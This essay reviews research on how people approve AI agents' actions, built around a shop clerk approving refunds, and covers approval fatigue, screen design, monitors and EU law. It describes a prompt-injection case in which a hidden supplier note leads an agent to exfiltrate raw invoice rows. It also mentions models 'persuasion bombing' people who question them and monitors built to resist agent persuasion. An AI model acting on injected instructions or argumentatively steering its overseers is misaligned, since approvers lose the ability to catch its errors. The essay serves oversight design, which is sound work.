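An approver who feels more responsible may reject more without necessarily catching more errors. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that you can tell little about people's accuracy from how often they follow an AI. Suppose 11 of the clerk's 40 refunds are fraudulent. If the clerk rejects those 11, every decision is right, but if the clerk rejects 11 genuine ones instead, only 18 of the 40 decisions are right (45%).

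People can object to how an AI reasons without knowing which of its answers are wrong, so explanations can increase rejections without making them more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI used people's biographies to predict whether they were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when explanations showed it relying on gendered words such as "he" or "she", but their decisions became neither better nor fairer.

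People also reject good advice to protect their reputation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which remote workers sorted images with AI recommendations. When an evaluator could see how often they had followed the AI, they followed it less and did worse work. They had reason to fear being marked down. When returning workers scored 20 other people's profiles, adopting three more AI recommendations lowered a profile's score by 1.08 points, more than a wrong answer did. Of the 70 workers who gave scores with a statistically significant link to AI use, 69 marked people down for it. The scorers were paid to predict who would get the most answers right, and had themselves just been judged for using AI.

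One would expect this from Lerner and Tetlock's review. The workers thought they knew what their audience wanted, so they gave it that instead of thinking harder about the images. The clerk is in a more awkward position because different audiences want different things. A manager may look down on someone who always agrees with the agent, but Tobia's participants were more lenient toward doctors who had followed an AI's advice.

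Even sincere effort can make decisions worse when the machine is better at the task. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people now undermine good decision aids by intervening, and that this will do more harm as AI improves. Students in Douer and Meyer's study did this when they overruled a classification system that was more accurate than they were. They would probably have scored even worse if someone had stressed their responsibility to them.

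Checking also takes time. Suppose one refund in a thousand is fraudulent and a proper check takes three minutes. Finding one fraud takes 50 hours, which at €20 an hour costs €1,000 to save €80. A clerk who feels deeply responsible for each refund might check them all anyway, while other customers wait. The shop would do better to check only batches with some sign of trouble.

The harm to approvers themselves is harder to estimate. Ackerhans and colleagues measured a threat to professional identity that came partly from having to sign for AI-based decisions. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) notes that organisations often overlook what happens to employees when AI enters this kind of work. Stress might still be acceptable if it prevented enough serious mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured both.

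### Caring without being able to check

A conscientious approver may also spend the extra effort studying the agent's reasons, which are on the screen, instead of checking the bank records, which are in another system. In the experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 people decided whether to lend money with an AI's help. Some of them saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each option, which a responsible lender would probably want to know. Seeing this forecast made people follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong. The forecast came from the same model as the recommendation, so people could not use it to catch the model's mistakes. These results are preliminary and come from a small pilot study.

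Being inclined to think hard doesn't reliably protect people from an AI's mistakes either. Cau and Spano reanalysed decisions in which an AI was wrong and reported low confidence, comparing explanations of the particular case with summaries of how the model works. Case explanations reduced copying of the AI's wrong answer from about 28% to 11% among people who don't especially enjoy thinking, but increased it from 17% to 24% among people who do. This is a hint at most, because the sample was only 133 decisions and the paper's own regression table implies much higher rates of copying in one of the two tasks. If the pattern is real, it may be because people who enjoy arguments are more willing to follow a bad one to its conclusion.

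Questioning a conversational agent's recommendation can make an approver's judgement worse. The D^3 Institute at Harvard summarises research on what it calls "persuasion bombing", in which professionals try to validate a model's output and the model responds with more arguments for its answer. A clerk who feels responsible might ask "are you sure about these eleven?" and get three more paragraphs about lost parcels. If the clerk can't check anything independently, the extra care only exposes them to more persuasion.

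These findings suggest that feeling responsible helps approvers catch errors mainly when they have the skill and information to check the agent's work. It can lead a capable clerk with access to the account numbers to use them, but it does little for a clerk who has only the agent's word. The experiments gave participants a fixed set of information, so they would have missed one way it might still help the second clerk. Outside the laboratory, a clerk who feels answerable for the refunds can go to the manager and refuse to approve any more until the screen shows where the money is going.

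## How should approval of AI agents' actions be designed?

Few experiments have tested what an approval screen should contain, though a clerk can reasonably refuse to approve any more refunds until the screen shows where the money is going. Most research on explanations has used separate decisions, each about a single loan, car or mushroom. An AI agent may instead send hundreds of requests in a row, some for irreversible actions, and each may depend on earlier steps that nobody checked. The agent usually writes the rationale too, so if it has misunderstood the task, its reasons will probably contain the same mistake.

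*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how earlier steps matter. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can't tell from the request that it breaks the user's instruction. A rationale such as "the auditor needs this report" would be true but wouldn't help the approver notice the problem.

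### How often do people approve?

In everyday use, people approve 97% of the permission requests made by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't simply approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger.

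Many users stop answering approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users use full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, although users supplied missing context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

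Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers produced a more worrying result. Partway through a coding session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the result to justify making the automated check the default for most subscribers in August 2026. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, but such a low rejection rate is still hard to dismiss.

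The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

People who don't work in software did better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. The 34 who decided on each action individually allowed these seven 40% of the time. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and may well have wanted. Without that call, the figure is 32%.

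Approval rates can also rise with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation over learned trust as the explanation, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers may have commented less because they found fewer problems, and the study didn't measure whether the code improved.

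### One request on three screens

Suppose a manager tells the shop's agent to refund customers whose parcels the courier lost. The courier's file lists 2,850 lost parcels and 1,150 late ones, and the agent misreads the late ones as lost. It then asks the clerk to approve 4,000 refunds of €80 each. The clerk could see this request on any of three screens.

| Screen | What the clerk sees |
| --- | --- |
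| Bare | Send 4,000 refunds? Approve / Reject |
| Persuasive | Send 4,000 refunds? The courier lost these parcels, so the customers are owed the full price. Paying today will prevent further complaints. Confidence: 96%. Approve / Reject |
| Consequence | Instruction: refund lost parcels only. €320,000 will leave the account at 17:00, and the bank cannot recall it. Strongest reason against: the courier delivered 1,150 of these parcels late, so €92,000 would go to customers who have their goods (show orders). Pay the 2,850 lost parcels and hold the rest / Send the late parcels to a colleague / Pay all / Pay none. Reason for your choice: |

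Hossain and colleagues ran the closest test of these differences. In their experiment, 80 volunteers approved or rejected an agent's requests. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
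| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

This is fairly good evidence against the bare screen. The drop in unsafe approvals from 55% to 24% is hard to attribute to chance, even with only 20 people per screen. About three quarters of the drop came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have added nothing (the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more). Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe. Real requests are much less likely to be unsafe, so people might check them less carefully.

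A consequence statement is reliable only if its source is. The agent in the refund example thinks the late parcels are lost, so it can't warn the approver that they arrived. Something else has to compare the payment list with the courier's file. Hossain and colleagues addressed this problem with a separate monitor, which records what the agent does and which files it uses but never reads the agent's own account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's automated check also doesn't see the agent's messages, in case the agent persuades it to make a bad decision. Including those messages and the results of the agent's tools made the check worse at spotting actions the user hadn't authorised. Perhaps human approvers should also see less of the agent's prose. That is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with the experiment by Lane and colleagues, in which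 narratives reduced people's correct overrides.

The persuasive screen has the weakest support. Its rationale repeats the agent's mistake and gives the clerk nothing to check. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people corrected the AI's mistakes less often when they saw a single suggestion with a rationale than when they saw arguments for and against several options. The confidence score could help if well calibrated, but a score based on the misread file would be misleading. Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* cites an experiment in which badly calibrated scores led people to follow flawed advice and disregard good advice. I would guess from these findings that the persuasive screen makes the clerk approve more readily and feel about as responsible as before, but no experiment has compared it with the other two screens.

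The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues is also the best support for showing approvers the strongest reason against a payment. Fregosi describes a pilot study in which 16 medical specialists diagnosed X-rays, then saw one image as evidence for a fracture and another as evidence against it. Their accuracy did not fall, and it improved among the more experienced specialists. Taking a second look at each X-ray might have helped by itself. Fregosi expects opposing explanations to make clinicians feel more responsible than a single recommendation does, and has planned an experiment to test this.

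*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to put objections where approvers can see them. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily identified faulty code when it failed visibly, but often missed silent defects while feeling confident. A clerk's confidence that 4,000 refunds look fine is therefore a poor substitute for a warning about the late parcels.

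The drone study supports real alternatives more strongly than any other element as a way to increase felt responsibility, but gives little support for them as a way to catch errors. Still, alternatives should make it easier for the clerk to act on an error once they have found it. In Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people supervising an agent avoided manipulative website designs better than people working alone in 14 of 16 tasks, often by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. They lost little by stopping, but if the clerk can only reject the whole batch, 2,850 customers with a valid claim have to wait. An option to hold the late parcels gives the clerk a meaningful choice. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's agent service already lets developers hand a proposed action to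 a person who can change its details.

The evidence for including a field for the clerk's own reason is weak, and nobody has shown that the field makes approvers feel more responsible. Accountability improves checking only under certain conditions, and a text box alone doesn't give the clerk anyone to answer to. A clerk in a hurry can also paste in the agent's rationale. The field might still be worthwhile for one large payment a day if a manager reads the answers.

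The whole consequence screen is therefore an extrapolation from tests of its parts, and the parts could interfere with one another. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the most information took about twice as long as those who saw the short description and found the work considerably more demanding. A clearer display can also make people overconfident. The display designed in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also increased false confidence.

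### Seven proposed safeguards

Matschak and colleagues propose seven safeguards against the overreliance they associate with explanations. Their experiment did not test any of these safeguards, and the evidence from other research is uneven.

The best-supported safeguard is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation, a form of cognitive forcing. It reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues but didn't eliminate it. The clerk can't usefully judge 4,000 refunds in advance, but could read the courier's weekly report and write down how many refunds to expect. Someone who had written "about 2,900" would have good reason to stop when asked to approve 4,000. Using the safeguard this way is an extrapolation from the experiment.

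Matschak and colleagues also suggest an interface that adapts to how much a person relies on the AI, for example by showing more contrasting explanations to someone who accepts everything. Showing arguments for and against has some support, but adapting the interface is harder to justify because the software can't tell from a high approval rate whether a clerk is relying on the agent too much or the agent is usually right.

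Another safeguard is to require people to justify accepting an explanation and changing their initial judgement. Research on accountability gives this some indirect support. But if a clerk has to write a paragraph to approve a payment and nothing to refuse one, they may start refusing good payments, so the shop should ask for a reason for either decision.

The sentence "Final decision authority remains with you" is the easiest safeguard to add and probably one of the least useful. In the experiment that tested the most similar measure, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. The sentence gives the clerk no information about the parcels, and someone who sees it 200 times a day will soon stop reading it. It may also be false if the agent can keep resubmitting a rejected batch.

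The other three proposals are to state the known limits of explanations, keep explanations visually separate from anything that looks like an endorsement, and show warnings such as "The explanation may be imprecise in cases like this." These seem harmless. However, the clerk can't work out which orders to open from a general warning, only from a specific fact such as "1,150 parcels arrived late."

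### Fewer requests, and more time for each

Better screens can't help an approver who has no time to use them. Two hundred requests a day take 33 minutes to review at 10 seconds each, a realistic pace given that Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request. At the 33 seconds that people took with the consequence display, the same requests would take 1 hour and 50 minutes, and if each needed a three-minute check, they would take ten hours. A shop that can spare only 33 minutes of the clerk's day could send the clerk only 20 requests, which would leave 100 seconds for each.

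According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a serious weakness, and Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information to judge. Users may be turning on automatic approval partly because the requests contain so little information.

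*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show that asking a reviewer to approve every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. When the simulated reviewer became less reliable after 25 requests, sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending 64% of actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not measure how quickly real people do.

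People don't necessarily check carefully when they have fewer requests. In one of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They approved those seven 46% of the time, slightly more often than participants who reviewed all 18 actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from a lighter load. But Anthropic's fresh testers also missed 83% of dangerous commands, and together these findings suggest that a lighter load gives people the chance to check carefully but doesn't ensure that they do.

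The shop therefore has to choose which requests the clerk should review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, unusual or high-impact ones. Only 0.8% of the agent actions Anthropic sampled appeared to be irreversible, which would be one or two in 200. The proportion is surely higher for an agent that mostly sends money, but the shop can lower it by holding payments for a day so that staff can cancel them. The software professionals in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an action as well as whether it matched what they wanted.

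An automated check can handle much of the rest. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block suspicious actions, one agent completed unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52. It also completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. For refunds, a rule that compares every payment with the courier's file would catch all 1,150 late parcels without the clerk, who could then spend the time on cases where the file is incomplete or a customer disputes it.

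The shop also needs to find out whether the clerk catches bad requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long people take and how often they reject or edit a request, and planting false requests that the system blocks before they take effect. The planted requests are the most informative, because a clerk who approves quickly and rejects nothing may simply be working with a good agent. If the clerk misses most of them, the shop shouldn't count the approval step as a safeguard. It could rotate the work, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes, or reduce the load and test again.

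### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

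These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys.

An agent that refunds lost parcels probably isn't high-risk under the Act, while one that decides who gets a loan probably is. For a loan agent, the bare screen would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because a person can't interpret an output correctly from a number and two buttons. The article doesn't require approval of every action or mention how responsible the overseer should feel. Faas and colleagues think that a choice between approving and ignoring a recommendation might satisfy the Act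 in some settings, but that choices with no real effect should not satisfy it. The text sets no minimum time per decision, so a company could provide every required function but give its staff only ten seconds to use them.

### Does this only prepare a scapegoat?

One objection is that making approvers feel responsible without giving them control just sets them up to take the blame. This objection is valid if a shop keeps the bare screen and adds "Final decision authority remains with you". The clerk would feel worse about the €92,000 loss but be no better able to prevent it, and the added sentence would help the shop put the clerk in a moral crumple zone.

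The available evidence strengthens the objection. Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, including one that set its own rules for the agent in advance and then approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about. Drone overseers felt responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented. People can evidently have these feelings without effective control, so a company shouldn't use a survey of how responsible its approvers feel as proof that its oversight works.

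But the objection doesn't count against the consequence screen if the clerk has time to use it, because that screen would show the clerk the relevant fact and let them act on it before the money is sent. If the clerk then pays for all 4,000 parcels without a good reason, it seems fair to hold them partly responsible. If the clerk had ten seconds and 199 other requests, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that workload. And if the bare screen didn't show the late parcels, the shop and the agent's developer are more responsible than the clerk.

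The shop can make these limits explicit. Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility ends, so that they don't become scapegoats. A useful notice might read, "You decide what to do about the late parcels. The operations manager answers for the accuracy of the courier file." The log should record what was on the screen, how long the clerk had and how many requests were waiting. The reason field should include the option "I could not check this", which would hold the payment and pass it to someone with more time. Without that option, the field mostly collects statements that the shop could later use against the clerk. These suggestions are also extrapolations, and a manager determined to blame the clerk could ignore all of them.

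Some approvals will remain impossible to do well because the agent acts too quickly or the approver lacks the expertise. In those cases, it is more honest to remove the approval step and make a named manager responsible for the payments, with the power to set spending limits and stop the agent. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) strongly preferred to approve an agent's important actions themselves, so some people may dislike losing that step. But a manager who spends an afternoon deciding which refunds the agent may send without approval has much more control over the €320,000 than a clerk who clicks "approve" 200 times a day.
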